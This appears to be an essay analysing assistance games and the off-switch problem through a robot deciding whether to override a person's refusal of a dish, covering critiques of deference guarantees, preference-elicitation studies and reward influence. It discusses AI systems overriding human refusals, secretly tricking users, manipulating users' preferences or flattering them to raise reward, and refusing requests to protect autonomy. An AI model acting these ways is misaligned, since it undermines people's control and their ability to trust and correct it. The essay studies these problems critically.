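Another problem is that Robbie himself makes the estimate that would justify overriding Harriet. He would get the same 6.8 even if he were overconfident. He could check how often she has enjoyed other dishes he gave an 80 percent chance, but only those she agreed to eat, and his guesses may have been most accurate for those dishes.

The calculation also measures only how the meal turns out for Harriet, so it leaves out her claim to decide what she eats. That claim does not depend on how well she predicts her own tastes.

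### Neth's objections to the guarantee

Russell presents the off-switch game as a step towards machines that are provably safe to control. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the proof relies on three premises that real machines may not satisfy. The first two come from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to this theorem.

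The first premise is that Robbie maximises expected utility. Some rival theories, such as Lara Buchak's, let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent may turn down free information because it might be misleading. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may turn it down too. Neth considers it reasonable to reply that designers should not build machines like this, but points out that many people are cautious in these ways and might want their assistants to be.

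Robbie must also be certain that he will revise his probabilities by Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth has shown in other work that an agent that gives any chance to updating wrongly should refuse free information in some situations. This is a strong objection to a guarantee, but a much weaker one to the claim that Robbie will usually do well to listen, because the situations in which he should refuse may be rare.

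The third premise is the one that Harriet's breakfast violates, that Robbie has perfect access to her preferences. Neth returns to the hotel that is worth between −10 and +90, and supposes that Harriet's answer is wrong with a small probability ε, whichever answer would be right. She might mishear, lie or deceive herself. Good bookings are worth 45 on average and bad ones −5, so deferring is now worth

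0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

When ε is more than about 1.2 percent, this is less than the 40 that Robbie gets by booking at once. In Russell's original example, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so Robbie should defer unless Harriet is wrong more than 31 percent of the time. The more confident Robbie already is, the lower the error rate at which deferring to Harriet becomes worse than booking.

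Good's theorem still holds in this example because deferring does more than give Robbie information. It also removes his option of ignoring Harriet's answer. If ε is 2 percent, he would put the chance that she would like the hotel at about 16 percent after hearing her refuse. Booking would still be worth about +2.8, because a good booking gains so much more than a bad one loses. If he were free to decide for himself, he would therefore listen to her and then book the hotel anyway. Neth observes that a machine that always seeks our input offers little reassurance if it then acts as it chooses.

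Robbie may be right not to defer when Harriet is so likely to be mistaken, and Neth agrees that this looks acceptable if Robbie's starting probabilities are reasonable. But the game was attractive because it seemed to keep us safe without requiring designers to specify human preferences correctly. If safety depends on the machine having sensible starting probabilities, designers must choose those well instead, which is also hard.

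Neth argues that failures to defer may not be rare, because people often send misleading signals about their preferences, and that even one failure could be disastrous if the action is irreversible. The strong assumptions needed to prove interesting guarantees may not fit real machines, while weaker assumptions fit more machines but support few guarantees.

Harriet's case supports Neth on the third premise. If Robbie's estimate is right, 80 percent of people in her position are refusing a dish they would enjoy, far more than 1.2 percent. Her case also suggests that a trial, where one is possible, would be a partial remedy because it would make her answer more reliable. The game leaves this option out, since Robbie can only act, defer or switch himself off.

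### Assistance as signalling

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reply to Neth and rebuild the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on the message. Harriet's private information is her tastes and the errors she is prone to make. Her message is a set of choices, such as pancakes over porridge and porridge over toast. Robbie uses Bayes' rule to estimate her utilities from these choices, picks a new option that he thinks might improve on what she has now, and either implements it, does nothing or defers to her.

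If Harriet makes no errors, deferring is always at least as good for her as the other two options. If she makes errors and Robbie is certain what she wants, he never defers, because letting her decide can only make the outcome worse. If she makes errors and he is uncertain, whether he should defer depends on how large her errors are compared with his uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot must represent its own uncertainty if it is to defer to people who make mistakes.

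Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, with the robot learning from 30 error-prone choices in each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, but robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they used rough approximations to Bayes' rule. This is the paper's answer to Neth's point about computation. It works well in practice but does not restore the guarantee, and Benavoli and colleagues accept that how a machine should keep updating its beliefs over time is an open problem.

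The model also covers cases where sending messages is a burden to Harriet. In these cases, Robbie will not consult her if he is certain of her tastes, even if she never makes mistakes. If he is uncertain, he consults her only if the expected benefit exceeds the burden. In Russell's hotel example, a question is worth asking if the burden on her is less than 8.

Neth worries that people may mislead a machine on purpose. Benavoli and colleagues reply that Harriet has no reason to, because Robbie is trying to maximise her utility and she does best by reporting her preferences honestly. But an honest report about a dish she has never tried can still be wrong.

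### What incomplete preferences change

So far Harriet has had a single ranking, even if she does not know all of it. Benavoli and colleagues next consider a person who judges options by several utilities and cannot always combine them. When she must choose anyway, they suppose she weighs the utilities against each other, with weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next.

In the earlier example, pancakes score 3 points higher than porridge on flavour and 2 points lower on health, so Harriet picks pancakes if she gives flavour a weight above 0.4. If that weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls below 0.4 on about 16 percent of mornings, and she picks porridge on those mornings. If pancakes were better on both flavour and health, she would always pick them, however much her weights varied.

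If Robbie assumes that Harriet has one fixed ranking, he will treat those mornings of porridge as mistakes. If he is also certain of the ranking, he will conclude that he should stop consulting her, although she has made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues blame this on making people choose between two options when they find neither better, which they consider a basic flaw in how developers collect preferences to train language models.

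Their remedy is to let Harriet say that she cannot rank the two. They prove that if she can do this and otherwise makes no errors, neither acting nor doing nothing is better for her than deferring. When each breakfast is better in one respect, the theorem does not show which to choose, and in the model Harriet keeps what she has unless the alternative is better. Robbie no longer mistakes a hard choice for a careless one, but he still has to leave the choice to her.

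The model treats Harriet's errors as random noise around tastes she otherwise knows, so it does not cover the case where she is systematically wrong about untried food. Benavoli and colleagues come close to this case when they discuss work by Garber and colleagues, who assume that the person and the machine hold different beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues accept that this assumption undermines both the original guarantee and their own, and they leave the problem for later. If Harriet's uncertainty is described in Harsanyi's way, whether she would like green eggs and ham is a fact about the world, so her 0.3 and Robbie's 0.8 are a disagreement of this kind.

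For a direct order to stop, the paper proposes a separate rule, under which a machine compares its options first by whether they comply with the order, and only then by how well they accomplish its task. (Utilities ranked this way are called lexicographic, after the ordering of words in a dictionary.) A fixed penalty for disobedience would not be enough, because the benefits of many tasks could add up to more than the penalty. If Harriet told a Robbie built this way to stop offering her the dish, he would stop, whether he thought she was giving up 6.8 units of utility or 6,800. She might miss a meal she would love, but her order would work even if his estimates were wrong.

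### Conversational assistants and undecided users

Most research on how assistants should handle vague requests focuses on asking clarifying questions. Two 2026 studies tested what happens when the user does not know the answers.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could answer a question about what they wanted, ask to see examples, or ask for a technical explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions directly, and 44 percent of participants asked for both kinds of help at some point. People stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation. These figures count any preference someone wrote down, so they do not show that participants would have been happy with the sweater.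 Some might also have answered if they had just seen the question again.

The researchers then built a test called CoShop, in which language models recommend clothes, films or books to simulated users. Each type of product has 100 users, and each user has one target item, based on a real person's purchases or ratings. A user starts out aware of only a few of her preferences. She can answer questions about some features as soon as the assistant raises them, but she needs to see an example before she can answer about others, and needs an explanation for the rest. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant recommends five items, and the user picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then.

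Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3 percent of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start, but users who had to form their preferences ended up with the target only 27.6 percent of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56 percent for any type of product. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0 percent when questions alone could bring out every preference and 27.7 percent when some preferences required examples or explanations.

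Although the models' instructions summarised the theory behind the test, none of the models volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 ended 37 percent of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm something they had already said. All five models showed examples, but often described them without mentioning features the user had not yet considered. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent.

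The simulated users in CoShop always form a preference after the right kind of help and never change it, so CoShop cannot show how well examples work on people. It is better evidence about the assistants, which relied on questions even when a user could not answer them.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to help users discover what they want. They describe someone who asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" but cannot describe that tone. She finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and only then realises that she wants something personal but restrained. Their simulated users have wishes arranged from general to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. A user can ask only for what she has already discovered. She discovers a more specific wish when the assistant asks about it directly or shows her something that satisfies it.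 If she knows only that she wants a pet in her poem, asking "What type of pet?" won't help her discover that she wants a cat, but showing her a poem about a cat may.

During training, the assistant earned a point for each newly discovered wish and lost up to a point for long replies. Compared with the best alternatives, the trained models helped simulated users discover about 10 percent more of their wishes, in conversations 32 percent shorter. When Kim and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers use the assistants for writing tasks, those who used the trained model were more satisfied and finished sooner.

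Simply telling a model to help users discover what they want had mixed results. With this instruction, one small model mostly asked clarifying questions, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0 percent. Another offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0 percent.

These results support offering Harriet something to react to when she cannot answer a question. A draft is also a better trial than a picture of a sweater, because part of an essay is a sample of the essay itself, while a picture does not show whether the sweater itches. But Kim and colleagues assume that users' wishes exist before the conversation, and they acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over people who start with no direction. In their simulator, an assistant earns no credit for a wish that was not on the user's list. Real users have no such list,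 so a developer who rewarded an assistant for each new wish a user expressed might be rewarding it for giving users wishes they did not have before.

### When each action is best

Serving without asking makes sense mainly when Harriet has given permission in advance, for example by telling Robbie to surprise her. Even then, he should have guessed well in similar cases before, and she should be able to leave the food on the plate. The case for acting without asking is also stronger when she cannot answer and waiting would harm her, as when a pan catches fire while she is asleep.

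Robbie should defer without comment if she has eaten the dish before, if her objection has nothing to do with its taste, if she has asked him to drop the subject, or if a suggestion would annoy her more than it is likely to help.

When Robbie or the person he is helping has information that the other lacks, and no small trial is available, his best option is to tell her what he knows and ask again. A patient deciding on an irreversible operation cannot try out the result, but a doctor can tell her how similar patients felt about theirs, and she can tell the doctor what matters to her. If someone knows both options well and still cannot rank them, Robbie should accept that as an answer and let her decide in her own time.

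A trial is best when the main unknown is how Harriet will react, and when the sample takes little money or effort, is easy to stop and is similar to the real thing. It is particularly useful when she and Robbie disagree about how likely she is to like something, because they don't have to agree before she tries it.

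## How far an assistant may press or influence the person

A bite can show whether Harriet likes green eggs and ham only if she takes it. Suppose she has turned them down, and Robbie thinks she would enjoy them. He could tell her why he thinks so, offer her a bite once, keep asking until she gives in, or slip some into her fruit salad.

| Method | Does she consent? | Can she undo it? | Is Robbie honest? | Does he respect a refusal? |
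|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling her why she might like it | Yes, if she then decides to try it | She can ignore what he says | Yes, if he also mentions what counts against the dish | Yes, if he says it once |
| Offering a bite once | Yes | She can spit it out | Yes, if he says what it is | Yes |
| Asking until she gives in | Doubtful, since she may eat only to end the asking | She can spit out the bite but not get the peaceful breakfasts back | Often | No |
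| Slipping it into her fruit salad | No | Not once she has swallowed it | No | No |

What Robbie tells Harriet can mislead her if he leaves something out. If he says that four in five people similar to her enjoy the dish, he should add that the figure covers only people who agreed to eat it. His reasons should also bear on whether she would enjoy it. "Your sister loves it" is good evidence if the sisters have similar tastes. But if Robbie says it because Harriet hates to disappoint her sister, he is pressing her, even though the sentence is true.

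In Dr. Seuss's book, the companion finally agrees to taste the dish, mainly so that Sam-I-am will leave him alone. Robbie's calculations would not stop him from pressing Harriet in the same way. He estimates that a bite is worth 8.68 to her, so if each request lowers her utility by 0.5 and she is sure to give in eventually, he could ask seventeen times and still count the result as a gain. He should not keep asking, because she has already answered. He has a reason to bring it up again if he learns something new about the dish or she seems to be having second thoughts.

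Pressing someone to try a food may not work, though the evidence comes mostly from parents and children. *Does parenting affect children's eating and weight status?*, a review, reports experimental evidence that pressure to eat can make children dislike a food and eat less of it. Survey results are more mixed. *The influence of parental practices on child promotive and preventive food consumption* counts 22 studies of pressure and healthy eating, of which 14 found no significant association. In six, children under more pressure ate smaller amounts of healthy food, and in two they ate larger amounts. *Parents’ perspectives and roles in influencing 10–12-year-old children’s fruit and vegetable consumption* notes that parents may also press because a child already refuses, so the experiments are better evidence of what pressure does. The experimental results may not apply to an adult and her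 cook, but they give Robbie no reason to press her the way Sam-I-am does.

### The case for a secret taste

One advantage of the fruit salad is that Harriet's expectations cannot spoil the taste. *Try It, You'll Like It* describes an experiment in which people in a pub compared ordinary beer with the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never heard about the vinegar, another heard before tasting, and a third heard after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred. Hearing about it before tasting significantly reduced people's preference for the vinegar beer, but hearing about it afterwards did not. If the colour of the eggs disgusts Harriet, telling her honestly what she is about to taste could ruin the trial.

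But Harriet will usually know what she is eating, so a secret taste is slightly different from the breakfasts she has to decide about. It could also harm her if, for example, she has an allergy Robbie doesn't know about. Lee, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*Good Beer Not Just a Matter of Taste*) that customers can easily feel tricked when they don't know what they are consuming, and that this limits how far a brewer should take the finding.

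Robbie can get most of the benefit with her permission. He could ask whether she would taste something with her eyes shut and be told afterwards what it was. She could first list the foods she never eats, so if she keeps kosher, she can rule out ham without learning what is on the spoon. She would then have agreed to the surprise, though not to the particular dish.

### Whether her enjoyment justifies the method

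Suppose Robbie uses the fruit salad anyway, and Harriet asks for more. It seems unreasonable to give him no credit, since he tried to help her and succeeded. Her opinion after eating is also better informed than her refusal was. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar reason for judging an assistant by what the person wants at the end, which is that people generally refine their wants over time.

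However, Harriet's enjoyment shows only that she likes the dish, and she may still resent the trick. Robbie also had to act before he knew she would enjoy it. He thought there was a one in five chance that she would hate the dish, and the lucky result does not make that a better gamble.

A further objection is that an assistant can itself produce the satisfaction that is supposed to justify its influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling truly content, though the result might have horrified her at the start. If her contentment at the end were enough to justify the assistant's influence, it would have done nothing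 wrong.

Harriet's enjoyment should therefore change Robbie's estimate of her taste, and he can offer her the dish openly next time. But he can't infer from it whether he may trick her again. To find out, he has to admit what he did and ask her, bearing in mind that she happened to like the result and that this may affect her answer.

### Preference update and preference change

The woman in that example came to want something different, whereas Harriet may only have found out what she liked all along. Russell draws this distinction on pages 241 and 242. In a preference update, Harriet learns more about her own preferences through experience. A preference change comes from something other than evidence about what her preferences are, and his extreme cases are drugs and brain surgery. It is an update if one bite shows Harriet that she likes green eggs, but a change if Robbie gives her a pill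 that makes her love anything green, even if she enjoys breakfast just as much.

Russell finds preference change troubling for two reasons. First, it is unclear whether a decision should follow the preferences Harriet has when she makes it or the ones she will have later. Doctors face this problem when patients change their wishes about treatment and end-of-life care after becoming seriously ill. Second, it is hard to see why anyone would choose to change their own preferences. If Harriet prefers porridge to eggs and knows that some experience would reverse her preference, she also knows that the experience would lead her to choose eggs, which she does not now want.

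In a legend that Russell also uses, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and orders them to ignore his later pleas for release. He wants his earlier preferences to count because he knows the song will bewitch him. But a patient who changes her mind about treatment after months of illness may understand her situation better than she did before. So neither earlier nor later preferences can always take priority.

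### What repeated tasting does

Acquired tastes are harder to classify than pills. *Optimising Repeated Exposure* gave children grated daikon, a white radish that was new to them, at different frequencies and compared them with a control group. The table shows average liking scores.

| Group | At the start | After the tasting period | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasted it once a week | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
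| Tasted it twice a week | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Control | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The weekly tasters' gain was statistically significant at every later measurement, while the control group's was not significant at first but was by six months. This difference does not establish that the weekly tastings worked, because the weekly group gained only 0.1 more than the control group, both by the end of the tasting period and by six months. Much of the rise must have had another cause. The children were growing older, and if the control group tasted daikon whenever they rated it, the ratings also gave them a little exposure to it.

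Other studies make a better case that exposure works. In *Increasing children's acceptance of vegetables*, a randomised trial, children who tasted a vegetable every day with their parents increased their liking and consumption of it more than either of two other groups did. *The Lasting Influences of Early Food-Related Variety Experience* describes infants who disliked a vegetable so much that their mothers had decided to stop offering it. After seven or eight more tastings, over 80 percent ate it and liked it as much as a vegetable they had liked from the start. Robbie would make the same mistake as those mothers if he dropped a dish after one grimace. *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children Through Taste Exposure* suggests that the mistake is common, since children usually need eight to ten tastings and carers often take a child's expression for genuine dislike.

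It is not obvious whether these children discovered a taste or acquired one. If the first mouthful had revealed a fixed taste, their liking should have jumped at once, but it built up over several meals. One explanation for the delay is that children learn that a strange food is safe. In that case, they may have been disposed to like the vegetable from the beginning but were too wary at first to enjoy it, which would be closer to discovering a taste than acquiring one.

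With some foods, the sensation itself seems to change. *Relationships Among Unpalatable Oral Stimuli, Saliva, Repeated Exposure, and Sensory Acceptance*, a dissertation on student-aged adults, reports that a bitter "tea" tasted less bitter after people had drunk it repeatedly. This looks more like a change in how the tea tasted to them than a discovery about how the first cup had tasted, though the change is mild and few people would object to it.

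Repeated exposure does not reliably make adults like a taste more. Stein, Nagai and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of repeated exposure and health-related information on hedonic evaluation and acceptance*, had people consume a bittersweet drink once a day for a week, and their ratings of it rose by 68 percent. But in *Sweet and sour preferences in young children and adults*, eight days of sweet or sour orangeade did not change adults' preferences. Liking can also fall. FoodNavigator's *Repeated exposures may offer better measure of consumer liking* (2011) describes a study by Kinnear and de Kock in which the sports drinks people preferred at first became less popular after 14 days while the others became more popular, so a single taste did not predict what people would like later.

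Robbie therefore learns from one bite how much Harriet likes green eggs now, but less about how much she would like them after ten plates. If he thinks she would acquire the taste, he should say so before he starts. "You might like this" sounds like an offer of one bite, and she could reasonably accept that but refuse ten servings of something unpleasant. Similarly, many people know they could learn to enjoy whisky but see no reason to.

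Russell's test of previewing two future lives does not show whether an acquired taste is an update or a change. Harriet might choose a life in which she came to love green eggs after ten plates over one in which a pill made her love them, even if the breakfasts in both were equally pleasant, because she would be judging how she came to enjoy them.

### Asking which changes she would accept

Russell proposes that machines learn what people think about the processes that change their preferences (pp. 243–244). He calls these views meta-preferences. A machine cannot avoid influencing Harriet's preferences, because it affects her experiences, and those affect what she wants. But she can still tell it what kinds of influence she accepts.

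Russell asks about processes instead of results because someone who names the result she wants already has a preference. If Harriet says that she wants to stop wanting cake so much, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. But she might think that travel, serious debate or time alone with her thoughts would leave her with better preferences, without knowing which ones. Russell calls these processes "preference-neutral" because the person does not expect them to push her in a particular direction. He compares them to experiments whose results nobody knows in advance.

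Russell is more doubtful about nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, meant to lead people to choose better. Each one relies on somebody's idea of a better life. He prefers aids that show people the long-term consequences of their decisions and help them act on preferences they already have.

The proposal would help Robbie a good deal. Harriet could tell him that he may surprise her with fruit but never with meat, and that he may raise a rejected dish again after a month. It is much harder to apply to larger changes, partly because neutrality depends on what one knows. Harriet may not know how ten tastings would affect her. If Robbie has records showing that they usually make people like a dish, the process is neutral given what she knows but not given what he knows. He could steer her toward preferences of his choosing by suggesting experiences whose effects only he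 can predict. He would at least have to tell her what he predicts.

Meta-preferences are also preferences, so they can be hard to know for the same reasons that it is hard to know whether Harriet likes green eggs. For example, she may think she hates surprises because she has never had a good one. Robbie can also influence her views about influence, and it is not obvious how many levels of preferences he should check. Russell admits that people will disagree about which processes are neutral. Even so, Harriet probably knows more about whether she minds being tricked than about the taste of a dish she has never eaten, because people have tricked her before.

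### The incentive to change her

So far we have assumed that Robbie acts only for Harriet's good. An assistant that instead maximises a measure of her satisfaction can also succeed by making her easier to satisfy. If Robbie's score is her daily rating of breakfast, he can learn to cook better, or he can lower her expectations until she rates plain porridge highly. Russell thinks something like this has happened on social media (pp. 8–9). An algorithm that maximises clicks can do better by making users more predictable, and he says that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. His argument shows that the incentive exists, but we would need separate evidence to know how much such algorithms have changed people's politics.

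Carroll, Russell and colleagues model the general problem. In their model, the score for each step depends partly on the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences, and the assistant's actions can change that state. Planning models usually score each step with a fixed reward function that doesn't depend on the person's state of mind.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, and doing nothing counts as zero, the total is zero after two exposures and +100 after three. So a system that plans for three or more steps scores highest by converting him, although he did not want this beforehand.

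We could change whose ratings count, but Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a weakness in each.

| What the assistant maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Each moment, as she rates it at the time | It gains by moving her into a state in which she gives high ratings |
| Everything, as she rates it at the end | It gains by winning her over, since her earlier objections do not count |
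| Everything, as she would have rated it at the start | It can trap her in views she would have outgrown |
| Everything, by the preferences she would have had without the assistant | It gives up on helping her improve on those preferences, and may still influence her badly |
| Her ratings at the time, but without altering how her preferences develop | It may be able to do little or nothing |
| Only the next moment | It may still use tricks that work at once, and it cannot plan ahead |
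| One set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgment |
| Only what every state of mind she could reach would rate at least as highly as inaction | It may be able to do little or nothing |

An assistant that relies on a person's starting preferences may change them by accident, even though it gains nothing from doing so. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to write, and once he is a poet he hates it. If the assistant still relies on his original preferences, it should keep him writing anyway.

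A system that looks only one step ahead will avoid some slow manipulation, because the reward would come too late to affect its choices. But it will also ignore delayed harm. For example, clickbait gets a click today but loses readers' trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it, though one that plans further ahead may learn not to.

The rule in the last row is the most cautious, and it may forbid even a bite. Harriet might taste the dish and find that she dislikes it, and she would then rate the bite at −0.6, which is worse than nothing. Yet by her own estimate beforehand, the bite was well worth taking. The rule treats a disappointing discovery like a harmful change because the model's states of mind combine beliefs with preferences. Robbie needs Russell's distinction here, even if it is hard to apply.

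The mathematics alone cannot determine whether influencing someone is acceptable. A man who dreads exercise might rate his first run at −100 and every later run at +100. His numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would be glad that someone talked him into running. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can change our judgment while the model stays the same. They conclude that there may be no objective that is right in every setting, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

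They also argue that common training methods resemble the rules that reward influence. For instance, training on people's comparisons of a language model's finished answers can reward the model for flattering those people or hiding information from them. This resemblance depends on simplifying assumptions. Still, rewarding an assistant for each wish its user discovers, as Kim and colleagues did in simulation, would carry a similar risk with real users.

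### When the menu confirms the guess

Robbie can also go wrong without changing Harriet, if he offers her only choices that fit what he already believes. Suppose her preferences are circular. When offered two dishes, she takes toast over pancakes, pancakes over porridge, and porridge over toast. When offered all three, she takes toast a sixth of the time, pancakes a third of the time and porridge half the time.

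Robbie follows the basic assistance game, CIRL, and assumes that she always picks whatever is best for her. He considers two possibilities equally likely:

- toast is worth 0 to her, pancakes 10 and porridge 5;
- toast is worth 0 to her, pancakes 5 and porridge 10.

Preparing all three dishes lowers the total by 1. He therefore values his options as follows:

- Pancakes and porridge: she gets 10 in either case.
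- All three: she gets 10 in either case, minus 1, which leaves 9.
- Toast and one other dish: she gets 10 or 5, for an average of 7.5.

He offers pancakes and porridge, she takes pancakes, and he concludes that the first possibility is true. If he offers the same pair every morning, she will confirm it every time. If he had offered all three, she would have taken porridge half the time, and he would have drawn the opposite conclusion. One time in six she would have taken toast, which neither possibility allows, so he could have realised that his model was wrong.

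He never makes that offer because, on his assumptions, he can learn everything he needs from her choice between pancakes and porridge. More mornings with the same two dishes would only make him more certain. If he allowed some chance that she has no fixed ranking, it would be worth giving up one point now and then to see how she chooses from a full menu.

The same assumption can lead him to approve of deception. Suppose Robbie hides burnt eggs under a sauce and assumes that Harriet would send back anything she objected to. She can't see that the eggs are burnt, so she eats them. Robbie infers that she doesn't mind the trick and does it again. Her silence can count as approval only if she knows what he did.

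### Room for autonomy

Russell has a general answer to the worry that machines like Robbie would end up running people's lives. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he says that a properly designed machine would intervene only as far as it could while preserving human autonomy. People do not want to become feeble and dependent, so a machine that serves their preferences would take this into account. It would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do when a child is old enough to learn.

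The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, says this picture is somewhat patronising. Russell agrees that the relationship between parent and child is the wrong model, because people are supposed to be in charge of the machines. He knows of no better model in nature or society.

Russell's answer assumes that people care about their autonomy, that a machine can discover how much, and that it will give this enough weight against everything else they want. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with his principle that behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, because someone who values autonomy but asks for help with everything behaves much like someone who doesn't value it. In his book, he expects that machines may insist on people keeping control, and that "myopic, lazy humans may disagree" (p. 255).

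Suppose Harriet tells Robbie to choose all her breakfasts from now on. If he refuses in order to protect her autonomy, he overrides her request because he thinks he knows what she really wants. He would justify serving her the green eggs the same way, although refusing to choose leaves her free to eat whatever she likes. Robbie could do better by choosing breakfast as she asked, telling her what the other options were, and making it easy for her to start choosing again.

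Russell thinks that solving the problem would take a cultural movement as well as design. The movement would lead people to value autonomy and ability more than comfort, and he describes it as preference engineering on a global scale (pp. 255–256). He adds that people might need superintelligent machines to help bring it about. Those machines would then be helping to form the preferences that are supposed to guide them.
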